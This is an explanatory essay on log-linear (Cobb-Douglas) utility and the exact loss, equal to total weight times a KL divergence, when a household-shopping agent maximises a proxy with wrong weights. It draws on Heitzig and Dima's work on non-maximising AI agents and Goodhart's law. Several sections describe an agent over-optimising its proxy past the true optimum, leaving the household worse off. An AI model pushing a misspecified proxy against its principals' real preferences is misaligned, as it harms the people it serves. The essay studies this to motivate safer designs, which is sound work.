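# How wrong weights cost utility when a log-linear (Cobb-Douglas) proxy is maximised

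## Log-linear utility, budgets and proxy weights

Log-linear utility is a formula for how well off a bundle of goods leaves someone. It multiplies the logarithm of the amount of each good by a weight for how much that good matters, then adds up the results. Economists like it because the best way to divide a budget under it has a very simple form. This also makes it convenient for studying a common mistake, in which someone divides a budget using estimated weights that differ from those of the person who will live with the purchases. The utility lost through this mistake can be calculated exactly.

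A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good, and it diminishes when each further unit adds less than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic version for money in 1738, on the assumption that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to what its owner already has. Log-linear utility applies the idea to several goods at once. Write x_j for the amount of good j and c_j for its weight. Then, with natural logarithms,

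u = c_1 log x_1 + c_2 log x_2 + … + c_k log x_k.

The marginal utility of good j is c_j / x_j. With a weight of 1, the 11th unit adds about 0.095 to utility and the 101st adds about 0.010. Doubling the amount adds 0.693 times the weight, whatever the starting amount.

The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies where log-linear utility adds: it raises each amount to the power of its weight and takes the product. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas developed it between 1927 and 1947 to describe how output depends on labour and capital, and economists later borrowed it for consumers. For two goods with weights 3 and 6 it is x³y⁶, and since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

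log(x³y⁶) = 3 log x + 6 log y.

Log-linear utility is the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas function. For two units of the first good and three of the second, the Cobb-Douglas value is 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 and the log-linear utility is log 5,832 = 8.67.

### What the logarithm adds

Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so the two functions rank all sure bundles alike. Lecture notes from Panteion University give the general result that any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function, including the logarithm, leaves the ordering of bundles unchanged. For a shopper who faces no risk, the choice between the two functions is a matter of convenience. Karaivanov's *The Consumer Problem and How to Solve It* uses the logarithm simply because sums are easier to differentiate than products.

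Gambles are different because they restrict how the utility function can be transformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the relevant kind of theorem. If someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries, and it is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means the only permitted changes are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Taking a logarithm is neither of these, so it changes what the function implies about risk.

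Switching from the Cobb-Douglas scale to the log-linear scale can change an agent's choices under risk. For example, an expected-utility maximiser with weight 1 on each of two goods might choose between a sure bundle of 3 units of each and a coin toss between 1 unit of each and 5 units of each. On the Cobb-Douglas scale, the sure bundle scores 9 and the coin toss averages (1 + 25)/2 = 13, so the agent gambles. On the log-linear scale, the sure bundle scores 2.20 and the coin toss averages (0 + 3.22)/2 = 1.61, so the agent takes the sure bundle.

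The size of a loss also depends on whether utility is written in log-linear or Cobb-Douglas form. Halving both amounts, from 10 to 5 or from 4 to 2, gives a log-linear loss of 1.39 in both cases, but a Cobb-Douglas loss of 75 in the first and 12 in the second. Judging two mistakes equally bad therefore requires choosing a scale, and choosing the logarithm is a substantive claim about the person's preferences. Even then the unit is arbitrary, because doubling every weight doubles every loss without changing any preference. A loss figure is meaningful only relative to the total weight C, the sum of the c_j. For instance, removing a tenth of every amount always produces a loss of 0.105 × C.

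### Dividing the budget

Suppose good j costs p_j per unit and the shopper has a budget B. The purchases must satisfy

p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + … + p_k x_k ≤ B.

It is easier to work with budget shares than with amounts. Let f_j = p_j x_j / B be the fraction of the budget that goes on good j, so that x_j = B f_j / p_j. Substituting this into the utility function and splitting the logarithms gives

u = Σ c_j log f_j + C log B − Σ c_j log p_j.

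Only the first term depends on how the shopper divides the money. Prices and the budget appear in the other two, which are the same for every division. The shopper should spend the whole budget, since more of any good with a positive weight always raises utility. The problem is then to maximise Σ c_j log f_j over shares that add up to 1.

Now move a sliver ε of the budget from good i to good j. Utility rises by about ε c_j / f_j on one side and falls by about ε c_i / f_i on the other. If the two differ, a move in one direction or the other helps, so at the best division the ratio c_j / f_j must be the same number for every good. Call it λ. Then f_j = c_j / λ, and because the shares add up to 1, λ must equal C. So

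f_j = c_j / C.

The right-hand side is the good's true share, w_j, which is its fraction of the total weight. Each term c_j log f_j is concave, so this division is a global maximum. Li derives the two-good version with a Lagrange multiplier in a teaching note from Miami University, and Karaivanov derives it by substituting the budget line into the utility function.

With weights of 3 on good A and 6 on good B, the total is 9, so the best budget shares are one third and two thirds. Suppose the shopper has 90 to spend, and A has a price of 1 and B a price of 2. The rule puts 30 on A and 60 on B, which buys 30 units of each. The last unit of money adds 3/30 = 0.1 of utility if spent on A and (6/30)/2 = 0.1 if spent on B. If the price of B doubles to 4, the shopper still spends 60 on it but buys only 15 units, and the last unit of money still adds 0.1 on either good.

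This independence from prices is peculiar to the log-linear utility function. For comparison, Karaivanov works through √x_1 + √x_2, where the best budget share for good 1 is p_2 / (p_1 + p_2). That share is a half at equal prices, but four fifths if good 2 costs four times as much as good 1, because the shopper shifts spending towards the cheaper good. A log-linear shopper with equal weights would spend half on each good at any prices. Errors in the log-linear weights are therefore unusually easy to isolate, since one can study them without knowing the prices.

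### The household's agent and its estimates

Jobst Heitzig and Simon Dima modelled an agent that shops for a household and must decide how much of each good to buy. The model forms an appendix to Heitzig's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), a sequence of online posts that began in March of that year and documents the work of SatisfIA, a research project he leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The project's researchers regard maximising an objective function as unsafe unless the function perfectly matches what people want. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. The researchers therefore design agents that keep chosen quantities within acceptable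 ranges and don't maximise any of them. The project's own example is keeping global warming between zero and two degrees with no fall in GDP.

Heitzig and Dima present the shopping model as a toy. It treats the household as one person with coherent preferences, which sets aside the hard problem of combining several people's wishes. It also assumes that the household ranks gambles by the expected value of u. Without that assumption, a utility loss would have no definite size. To motivate the formula, they suggest that the household uses its purchases to produce a single final good, with a Cobb-Douglas production function, and gets logarithmic utility from that good. Together, these two convenient assumptions would yield a weighted sum of logarithms.

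The agent has only an estimate of each of the household's weights. It maximises a proxy, a utility function of the same log-linear form with the estimates in place of the true weights. The budget rule also applies to the proxy, so the agent spends a share v_j of the budget on each good j. This proxy share is the good's estimated weight divided by the sum of the estimated weights. The agent is a face-value agent, meaning that it treats the estimates as exact.

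In Heitzig and Dima's illustration, the true weights are 3 for A and 6 for B, and the agent's estimates are 0.2 and 1.2. Both estimates are far too low, but the agent overspends on B because only the ratio of the weights determines how it splits the budget. It has understated A by a factor of 15 and B by a factor of 5, so it spends one seventh of the budget on A and six sevenths on B, where the household would want one third and two thirds. The household ends up with three sevenths of the A it should have had and nine sevenths of the B. If the agent had understated both weights by the same factor, it would have split the budget correctly. The utility lost from wrong shares is C times the KL divergence, a standard quantity from information theory, between the true and the proxy shares.

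### Goodhart's law and its two claims

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version, which SatisfIA quotes, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they separate four mechanisms:

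- Regressional: choosing what scores well on an imperfect proxy also means choosing whatever noise pushed the score up.
- Extremal: extreme proxy values occur in conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the choice of proxy.

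Only the regressional and extremal mechanisms can occur in the shopping model, because nobody games the weights and the agent's purchases don't change what the household wants.

Discussions of Goodhart's law often blur a distinction that applies to all these mechanisms. The post *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims. The first is that maximising a proxy raises the true goal by less than maximising the goal itself would, which is close to a tautology because the goal can't exceed its own maximum. The second is that as someone pushes the proxy harder, the goal rises more and more slowly and eventually falls. This second claim is false for some pairs of proxy and goal.

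The post constructs such pairs by taking a proxy U and a goal V that eventually falls as U is maximised, then defining a new goal as 2U − V. If U rises from 10 to 12 while V drops from 10 to 9, the new goal rises from 10 to 15, more than twice as fast as the proxy. A less artificial case is someone who cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off. Commenters objected mainly that 2U − V has the proxy written into it, whereas Goodhart's law concerns proxies that people pick because they tracked the goal in the past. They argued that a past correlation is no reason to expect a future one far outside familiar conditions. The post's author answered that V and 2U − V share the same proxy and are about equally hard to define, so any reason to expect harm must come from something specific about human values.

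The objection is fair when a proxy's track record is all we know about it. But the shopping model states the relation between proxy and goal explicitly, so we can compute what happens. The figures below use the weights from the illustration above and omit the constant terms for prices and budget.

| Share of budget on B | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.97 | −6.24 |
| 66.7% (true optimum) | −0.71 | −5.73 |
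| 85.7% (proxy optimum) | −0.57 | −6.76 |
| 95% | −0.66 | −9.29 |

An agent that starts from an even split and moves money towards B raises both the proxy and the household's utility until B has two thirds of the budget. Beyond that point the proxy keeps rising but the household's utility falls, which is over-optimisation. At the proxy's maximum, the household is worse off than with the even split. One commenter on the post compared this to a rifle sighted slightly to one side of the bullseye. Moving the shot closer to the aiming point helps at first, but within the last inch or so it can take the shot further from the bullseye.

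If the agent instead starts with 95% on B and moves money towards A, both utilities rise all the way to the proxy's maximum. Near that maximum, the proxy has almost levelled off while the household's utility is still climbing steeply, which is the reverse of the pattern in the post. So whether the second claim holds depends on where the agent starts, even when the weights are the same.

Only the second claim bears on whether an agent should maximise its proxy. Falling short of the true optimum is not a reason to stop early, because an agent that has only estimates cannot aim at the true optimum, and stopping early might leave it even further away. Stopping early is justified only if true utility falls, at least on average over the agent's likely errors, as the agent picks options that rank higher on the proxy. Heitzig and Dima tested this by simulation and found such a fall when the errors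 in the weights were large but not when they were moderate.

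## The exact loss from wrong weights

The household's best attainable utility and the utility it gets from the agent's shopping differ only in how the money is split, so subtracting one from the other gives the proxy loss. Write K for the price and budget terms, which are the same for every split. If the agent knew the true weights, it would spend the true share w_j on each good, and since c_j = C w_j the household would reach

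u* = C Σ w_j log w_j + K.

The agent spends the proxy share v_j instead. The weights in front of the logarithms remain the household's own, because the household is the one that lives with the purchases:

ũ = C Σ w_j log v_j + K.

In the difference K cancels, and log w_j − log v_j is log(w_j / v_j), so

L = C Σ w_j log(w_j / v_j) = C × D(w‖v).

D is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which statisticians use to measure how far an approximate probability distribution is from the true one. Nothing in the shopping model is random, but budget shares, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to 1. The same formula gives the growth a gambler gives up by betting on wrong probabilities.

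Heitzig and Dima describe the loss as "precisely" the KL divergence between the true and estimated weights. Their algebra is right, but the wording is loose because the loss is C times this divergence.

In their example, with true shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and proxy shares of 1/7 and 6/7,

D = (1/3) log(7/3) + (2/3) log(7/9) = 0.2824 − 0.1675 = 0.1149,

and since the total weight is 9, L = 9 × 0.1149 = 1.03. This agrees with the utilities of −5.73 at the true optimum and −6.76 at the proxy's optimum.

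### Why the loss is never negative

The second term in that sum is negative because the household gets more of good B than it would have chosen. Gains like this on over-weighted goods can never outweigh the losses on the others. The proof needs only the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1. The inequality holds because z − 1 − log z has slope 1 − 1/z, which is negative below 1 and positive above it, so the expression has its minimum at z = 1, where it equals zero.

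Apply the fact with z = v_j / w_j, summing over the goods that have a positive true weight:

−D = Σ w_j log(v_j / w_j) ≤ Σ w_j (v_j / w_j − 1) = Σ v_j − Σ w_j ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the w_j sum to 1 and the v_j sum to at most 1. The v_j sum to less than 1 if the agent also spends money on goods the household doesn't value. So D is at least zero, and it equals zero only if every v_j equals w_j. This is Gibbs' inequality from information theory.

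In economic terms, the last bit of money spent on each good adds the same utility at the best split, at a rate of C per whole budget. In the example, the agent moves 19.0% of the budget from A to B. If that rate stayed constant, A would lose 0.190 × C and B would gain the same amount. But each successive unit taken from A was worth more than the one before, so A's loss is 0.282 × C. Each successive unit added to B is worth less, so B's gain is only 0.168 × C. The household loses the difference, 0.115 × C.

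Only the shares matter, so multiplying both estimates by 5, from 0.2 and 1.2 to 1 and 6, leaves the loss unchanged, even though the estimate for B is now exactly right. An agent can therefore still cause a loss when one weight is correct if the other is wrong.

### The loss in money

A loss of 1.03 units of utility is hard to interpret, since the unit is arbitrary. It becomes easier to judge as a share of the budget. Multiplying the budget by s, with the split unchanged, multiplies every amount by s and changes utility by C log s. A correctly spent budget of s × B is as good as the agent's spending of B when

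C log s = −C × D, so s = exp(−D).

The budget-equivalent loss is therefore

1 − exp(−D).

C cancels, and the loss doesn't depend on prices or the size of the budget. In the example, exp(−0.1149) is 0.891, so the error lowers utility as much as losing 10.9% of the budget would.

With 90 to spend and prices of 1 for A and 2 for B, the agent buys 12.86 units of A and 38.57 of B, which give the household 29.58 units of utility. Splitting 80.23 correctly would buy 26.74 units of each good and give the same utility. The household could therefore give up 9.77 of its 90 and be no worse off if someone with the right weights did the shopping. Compensating the household while leaving the agent in charge would cost more, because the agent would misspend the extra money too. It would need exp(D) times the original budget, or 12.2% extra.

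This measure also avoids having to choose between the log-linear and Cobb-Douglas scales. It depends only on the smaller budget that would buy an equally good bundle, and that budget is the same for both functions because they rank all sure bundles alike.

Economists had a version of this measure long before the shopping model. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, measured how far consumers' spending departs from the maximum of an estimated utility function by comparing what they spend, e, with the smallest sum, m, that would leave them equally well off at the same prices. He called the difference "wasted expenditure". For a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents a_j add up to 1, m/e is the product of the terms (f_j / a_j)^(a_j), where f_j is the observed budget share. This product equals exp(−D(a‖f)), so the wasted fraction, 1 − m/e, is the budget-equivalent loss, with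 the estimated exponents in place of the true shares and the consumers' spending in place of the agent's.

Varian's figures for American consumption can be used to check the KL formula. He estimated exponents of 0.152 for durable goods, 0.461 for nondurables and 0.387 for services from the average shares of spending between 1947 and 1987. His data for 1947 imply actual shares of 14.5%, 63.4% and 22.1%. The formula then gives D = 0.077 and a loss of 7.4%, which matches the waste he reports for that year. This is the largest waste in the series under this method, and the average is 2%.

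These numbers confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence of whether Americans overspent on nondurables in 1947. A Cobb-Douglas function requires constant budget shares, but the share of services in the data rises from 22% to 57%. Varian points out that a more flexible function would fit better, so he treats his figures as upper limits on the waste.

### Do people judge budgets this way?

The formula is exact for anyone with log-linear utility, but whether people rank bad budgets as the formula does is an empirical question. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Someone's ideal split of 100 among three items is 50, 30 and 20, and the choice is among three other splits:

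| Split | Sum of absolute deviations | Straight-line distance | Smallest ratio to the ideal | Budget-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 12.7 | 0.82 | 2.5% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **12.6** | 0.85 | **2.1%** |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | **0.86** | 3.0% |

A different split is best under each of the first three measures, as marked in bold. The last column, which follows from the KL formula, has the same best split as straight-line distance.

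The researchers ran polls in Israel in which participants stated their ideal government or municipal budget and then chose between pairs of other budgets. Ten of the polls compared five models in pairs. The KL formula and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two budgets, each did better than most of the other models. But in each one's weakest comparison, only about a fifth to a quarter of participants made at least 90% of their choices in line with it.

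Other results fit the log-linear loss better. Almost 90% of participants gave answers consistent with a budget getting better as it moves in a straight line towards their ideal, which is also true under the KL formula. Many also judged an increase differently from an equal decrease, or cared more about deviations in some items than in others. The KL formula allows for both, but so do many other formulas. The polls concerned public money, and only 1,778 of the 3,408 sets of answers passed the attention checks, so they are at best indirect evidence about a household's shopping. Amster and colleagues still give a reason to treat log-linear utility as an assumption about a particular person rather than a description of people in general.

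### The loss in terms of the errors

So far the formula takes shares as its input, but an agent's mistakes are easier to describe weight by weight. The log error e_j is the logarithm of the estimated weight over the true weight. It is 0.69 for an estimate that is twice too high and −0.69 for one that is half what it should be. The estimated weight is then c_j exp(e_j), and dividing by the sum of the estimated weights gives the proxy share:

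v_j = w_j exp(e_j) / Σ w_i exp(e_i).

Taking logarithms,

log(w_j / v_j) = log(Σ w_i exp(e_i)) − e_j.

The first term on the right is the same for every good. Averaging both sides with the true shares as weights therefore gives

L/C = log(Σ w_j exp(e_j)) − Σ w_j e_j.

In the example, the estimates are too low by factors of 15 and 5. The weighted average of the ratios 1/15 and 1/5 is 0.1556, and its logarithm is −1.861. The weighted average of the logarithms of the two ratios is −1.976. The difference is 0.115, as before.

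This form shows why an error shared by all the weights is harmless. Adding the same number a to every log error raises both terms by a, so their difference does not change. Only uneven errors reduce utility. The first term is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the error factors, and the second is the logarithm of their geometric mean, which is never larger. Economists use the same expression, called the mean log deviation, to measure income inequality.

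### Small errors cost very little

When the log errors are close together, the exact expression reduces to something much simpler. Let ē be the weighted average Σ w_j e_j, and let d_j = e_j − ē be each good's deviation from it. Since a common error cancels, the d_j can replace the e_j, and since their weighted average is zero, the second term vanishes:

L/C = log(Σ w_j exp(d_j)).

For small d, exp(d) is approximately 1 + d + d²/2. The weighted sum of the ones is 1 and the weighted sum of the d_j is 0, which leaves

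Σ w_j exp(d_j) ≈ 1 + V/2, where V = Σ w_j d_j².

V is the variance of the log errors, with each good counted in proportion to its true share. The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is roughly that number, so

L ≈ C × V/2.

For two goods, V is w_A w_B (e_A − e_B)². The table compares the resulting approximation with the exact D.

| True weights | Estimates | Exact D | V/2 | Budget-equivalent loss |
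|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 3.146 and 5.692 | 0.00113 | 0.00112 | 0.11% |
| 3 and 6 | 3.3 and 5.4 | 0.00457 | 0.00447 | 0.46% |
| 3 and 6 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.115 | 0.134 | 10.9% |
| 1 and 99 | 100 and 99 | 0.642 | 0.105 | 47.4% |

In the second row, one weight is 10% too high and the other is 10% too low. The approximation is about 2% below the exact figure, and the household loses less than half a percent of its budget. The log errors in the first row are half as large and the loss is a quarter of the size, as expected from a formula that squares them. In the third row, the original example, the two error factors differ threefold, and the approximation is only 17% too high.

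Small errors cause only small losses near a smooth maximum. At the best split, moving a little money between goods has no first-order effect on utility, so the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Jones (2011), in *Misallocation, Economic Growth, and Input-Output Economics*, makes this point about whole economies, using a model in which workers produce either steel or lattes and a Cobb-Douglas function combines the two into national output. With equal exponents, output is highest when labour is split equally. His formula implies that putting 45% of workers into steel reduces output by 0.5%, putting 25% there reduces it by 13.4%, and putting 5% there reduces it by 56.4%.

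Moderate errors in the estimated weights are therefore tolerable. Varian suggested that 5% might be a reasonable limit for calling a firm's behaviour nearly optimal, though he said the right limit depends on the problem. In the shopping model, a 5% budget-equivalent loss corresponds to log errors with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Estimates are then typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and few people could state their own weights much more accurately.

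Jones doubts, however, that moderate errors reduce output so little in practice. He suspects that real economies follow a different curve, on which having a quarter of workers in steel would already reduce output by more than half. He also finds the Cobb-Douglas curve implausible at the other end, where raising steel's share of workers from 1% to 2% would increase output by 41%. Gains that large would make it hard to explain why badly run countries don't reform. This is his judgement rather than an estimate, but it is a reason to check the curve before assuming that losses are mild in other settings.

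Even within the log-linear model, the half-variance rule fails badly in the last row of the table. The true weights are 1 and 99, and the agent overstates the small one a hundredfold. It then spends half the budget on a good that should get 1%, and loses the equivalent of 47.4% of the budget. The approximation gives D as 0.105, or about 10% of the budget, because V weights the squared error by the good's tiny true share. The exact formula uses exp(e_j), which is 100 here and offsets the small share. The first term the approximation omits is one sixth of the weighted average of d_j³, which is large and positive when a minor good has a far higher log error than the rest. The variance is therefore a poor guide to the loss when the agent badly overstates a good with little true weight. The rule also fails for severe understatement, because the exact loss grows only in proportion to the log error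 while V grows with its square. Both become infinite as a proxy weight falls to zero.

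## Over-weighting and under-weighting compared

An agent that gives one good too much weight leaves the household short of everything else, while one that gives it too little leaves the household short of that good. To compare the two mistakes, suppose the good's true share is w, and the agent multiplies its true weight by a factor r but gets every other weight right. Then r is above 1 for over-weighting and below 1 for under-weighting.

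The estimated weights then add up to C(1 − w + rw), and the good's proxy share is

v = rw / (1 − w + rw).

Its log error is log r and the log error of every other good is zero. Putting these into the general formula L/C = log(Σ w_j exp(e_j)) − Σ w_j e_j gives

D(r) = log(1 − w + rw) − w log r.

The number of other goods doesn't matter, because the agent has their relative weights right. It divides the remaining money among them in the correct proportions, so they can be treated as a single good with a true share of 1 − w.

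D is zero at r = 1. With e = log r, D = log(1 − w + w exp(e)) − w·e, and its slope with respect to e is v − w, the share the good gets minus the share it should get. The slope is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1, so the loss grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction.

It also grows without limit in both directions. As r falls towards zero, the term rw vanishes and

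D ≈ w log(1/r) + log(1 − w).

As r rises, rw becomes much larger than 1 − w, and

D ≈ (1 − w) log r − log(1/w).

Once the error is extreme, the utility loss grows with the logarithm of the error, at rate w if the good's weight is too low and 1 − w if it is too high, where w is the good's true share. For a good with a true share of 10%, making the weight another ten times too low removes about 21% of the budget's remaining value, while making it another ten times too high removes about 87%.

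### Equal factors and equal shares

Suppose coffee has a true share of 10%. The table compares errors that change its weight by the same factor with errors that change its budget share by the same amount. In every row, the agent divides the rest of the money correctly.

| Error | Coffee's budget share | Coffee bought, relative to the best amount | Everything else, relative to the best amount | Budget-equivalent loss |
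|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 10 times too high | 52.6% | 5.26 | 0.53 | 33.7% |
| Weight 10 times too low | 1.1% | 0.11 | 1.10 | 12.7% |
| Share 9 points too high | 19% | 1.90 | 0.90 | 3.0% |
| Share 9 points too low | 1% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 13.5% |

Over-weighting is much worse than under-weighting in the first pair of rows and much milder in the second. The two comparisons differ because a factor of ten raises the budget share much more than it lowers it. Overstating the weight tenfold adds 42.6 points to the share, while understating it tenfold removes only 8.9. An agent needs to overstate the weight by a factor of only 2.1 to add 9 points, but must understate it by a factor of 11 to remove 9.

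In all four rows, the household loses utility because it gets too little of goods it values. When the weight on coffee is ten times too high, the other goods, which carry nine tenths of the true weight, shrink to about half their proper amounts. This lowers utility by 0.578 × C, while the extra coffee raises it by only 0.166 × C. When the weight is ten times too low, the household gets a ninth of the coffee it should have. Coffee carries only a tenth of the true weight, so this lowers utility by 0.221 × C, and the extra amounts of other goods raise it by 0.085 × C.

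The same accounting explains the last two rows. Raising coffee's share to 19% takes only a tenth away from everything else, a mild shortage of important goods. Cutting it to 1% reduces utility more because it takes away nine tenths of the coffee, a severe shortage of a minor good. A large over-weighting loses so much utility because it causes a severe shortage of the goods that have most of the true weight.

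Statisticians who study proportions also have to choose between comparing them by differences and by ratios. *Which country epitomizes the world?* (2018), which compares the make-up of national populations, contrasts Euclidean distance, based on differences between shares, with Aitchison distance, based on their ratios. The household's loss follows neither distance. Changing one weight by a factor and recalculating the shares is an example of what *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) calls perturbation, which means multiplying the components and then rescaling them to add up to 1. A weight ten times too high is exactly as far from the truth in Aitchison distance as one ten times too low, whereas in Euclidean distance shares of 1% and 19% are equally far from 10%.

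Varian preferred his measure of wasted money to distance because a consumer can buy quantities far from the predicted ones and still waste little money. By his measure, neither over-weighting nor under-weighting is worse in general. Someone who estimates weights, and might be wrong by a similar factor in either direction, risks wasting more by overstating a minor good's weight. If they instead set budget shares directly, and might be wrong by a similar number of percentage points in either direction, the greater risk is setting a minor good's share too low.

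For a very minor good, the comparison by factors takes a simple form. If w and rw are both small, log(1 − w + rw) is roughly w(r − 1), so

D ≈ w(r − 1 − log r) = w(exp(e) − e − 1).

Statisticians call this a LINEX (linear-exponential) loss, which *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) describes as exponential on one side of the truth and linear on the other. Here the loss is exponential in the log error for over-weighting and linear for under-weighting. If the true share is 1%, a weight ten times too high costs 6.1% of the budget, and one ten times too low costs 1.4%. The LINEX approximation fails once the good takes up a substantial part of the budget, and the loss then grows only in proportion to the log error.

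### The reversal at one half

Only the ratios between weights affect the split, so making one weight ten times too high has the same effect as making all the others ten times too low. If coffee has a true share of 10%, the other goods together have 90%, so under-weighting coffee loses as much utility as over-weighting a single good with a 90% share by the same factor. In symbols, D(w, r) = D(1 − w, 1/r), where w is the true share and r is the factor by which the weight is multiplied. Whichever direction is worse for small shares is therefore less harmful for large ones, and the two are equally harmful at a share of exactly one half.

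In both comparisons, the third derivative of the loss determines which direction of error loses more utility when errors are small. The squared term in the loss is the same for an error and its opposite, so the difference comes mainly from the cubic term, which changes sign.

For errors by a factor, the first three derivatives of D with respect to e are

D′ = v − w, D″ = v(1 − v), D‴ = v(1 − v)(1 − 2v).

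At e = 0 the proxy share v equals w, so the third derivative is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w). The difference between over-weighting and under-weighting by the same factor is then

D(e) − D(−e) ≈ w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) e³ / 3.

This is positive if w is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it.

For errors in the budget share, let v = w + g. The loss is

D = w log(w / (w + g)) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − w − g)),

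and its third derivative with respect to g, at g = 0, is

2/(1 − w)² − 2/w² = −2(1 − 2w) / (w²(1 − w)²).

The factor 1 − 2w appears again, now with a minus sign, so when w is below one half, a share that is too low reduces utility more than one that is too high by the same number of points. The reverse is true when w is above one half.

These expansions cover only small errors, but each asymmetry has the same direction for large ones. When the weight is wrong by a factor r above 1, the slope of the loss against the log of the factor is w(1 − w)(r − 1) / (1 − w + rw). At 1/r, the size of the slope is w(1 − w)(r − 1) / (w + r(1 − w)). When w is below one half, the first denominator is smaller for every r above 1, so over-weighting by a given factor always loses more utility than under-weighting by the same factor.

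Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved the equivalent result for shares, in terms of probability forecasts. The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If two forecasts miss the true probability of an event by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to even odds scores better on average. Similarly, of two equal and opposite errors in a good's budget share, the one that moves the split between that good and all the rest towards half and half loses less utility.

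The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In the coffee example, lowering the share by 5.8 points loses about as much utility as raising it by 9 points. This asymmetry depends on the logarithm. Machete showed that the Brier score, which uses squared differences, treats equal errors in either direction alike, while the spherical score, another common rule, favours the forecast further from even odds.

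Since the shares add up to 1, at most one good can have more than half the weight. For any good with less than half, over-weighting by a given factor loses more utility than under-weighting by the same factor.

### The footnote on overestimation

The loss formula can seem to imply that exaggerating a weight is beneficial. Writing ĉ_j for the estimated weights and Ĉ for their sum, the loss is

L = Σ c_j log(c_j / ĉ_j) + C log(Ĉ / C).

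If the agent overstates one good's weight, that good's term in the first sum is negative. For example, if coffee's weight is ten times too high, the coffee term is −0.230 × C.

Heitzig and Dima raise this puzzle in a footnote to the shopping model. They answer that overstating one weight also increases the sum of the estimates, which reduces the budget share of every other good, and that this effect outweighs the negative term. In the coffee example, it adds 0.642 × C, giving a net loss of 0.412 × C. The footnote is only about large overestimates, but Gibbs' inequality also applies to smaller ones.

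They also point out, correctly, that under-weighting has no matching effect large enough to cancel the loss it causes, because the sum of the estimates still contains all the other weights and can't approach zero. With coffee's weight ten times too low, coffee's own term adds 0.230 × C to the loss and the smaller sum takes off only 0.094 × C. However low the estimate goes, the sum never takes off more than 0.105 × C.

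But the footnote treats over-weighting mainly as a puzzle about the sign of the loss. The main discussion contains a warning about goods whose estimated weights are far too low, for which the loss goes to infinity as the estimate approaches zero. It omits that the loss from over-weighting is also unbounded, and that it grows faster for any good with less than half the total weight.

This omission matters if someone uses the warning to decide which estimates to check. When coffee's weight is ten times too high, the household buys too little of everything else, even though the estimates for those other goods are correct. Someone looking only for weights that are too low would find no errors. Comparing the proxy shares with the household's idea of a sensible budget would reveal the problem, because every share except coffee's would be about half what it should be.

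The emphasis on undervalued goods is partly justified, because an estimated weight of zero makes the loss infinite, and no finite overestimate can do that while the other weights are correct. Discussions of the logarithmic scoring rule have a similar emphasis. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the rule harshly penalises a forecaster who gives a very low probability to what then happens. But a forecaster can also assign very low probabilities by being too confident in one outcome, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Likewise, a gambler who stakes too much on one outcome has too little on the others.

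### How much one wrong weight can cost

Although the loss has no upper limit as r changes, it does have one for any given r, whatever the good's true share. The second derivative, v(1 − v), is never more than a quarter, so

D ≤ (log r)² / 8.

Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, use this bound in a different setting. D has the same formula as a function that probability theorists use to show that averages of many random outcomes are rarely far from their expected value. Under this bound, getting a single weight wrong by a factor of two costs at most 5.8% of the budget, and getting it wrong by a factor of ten costs at most 48.5%.

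Setting the derivative of D with respect to w to zero gives the share at which a given error does most damage:

w = 1/log r − 1/(r − 1).

When a good's weight is ten times too high, the loss is greatest if the good's true share is 32%, and it then equals 46.2% of the budget. A good with a much smaller share would still take only a modest part of the budget after a tenfold overestimate, and if the share were much larger, there would be little value in the other goods to lose. When the weight is a hundred times too high, the worst share falls to 21%, because even a fairly minor good can then take most of the budget.

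Work on the same function also shows how far the half-variance rule, D ≈ V/2, can go wrong when only one weight is in error. The variance V is then w(1 − w)(log r)². Berend and Kontorovich also prove a sharper bound that depends on the share, known as the Kearns–Saul inequality:

D ≤ (1 − 2w)(log r)² / (4 log((1 − w)/w)).

The two sides are equal at r = ((1 − w)/w)², which is 81 for a share of 10%. At that point the true D is about twice the half-variance figure, and the loss is 82.8% of the budget, compared with 58.1% under the rule. Schlemm (2014) proved in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* that the ratio of D to (log r)² has only one peak. The rule's relative error for an over-weighted 10% good therefore increases until r reaches 81, then declines. For a share of 1%, the true D can be nearly 11 times the half-variance figure.

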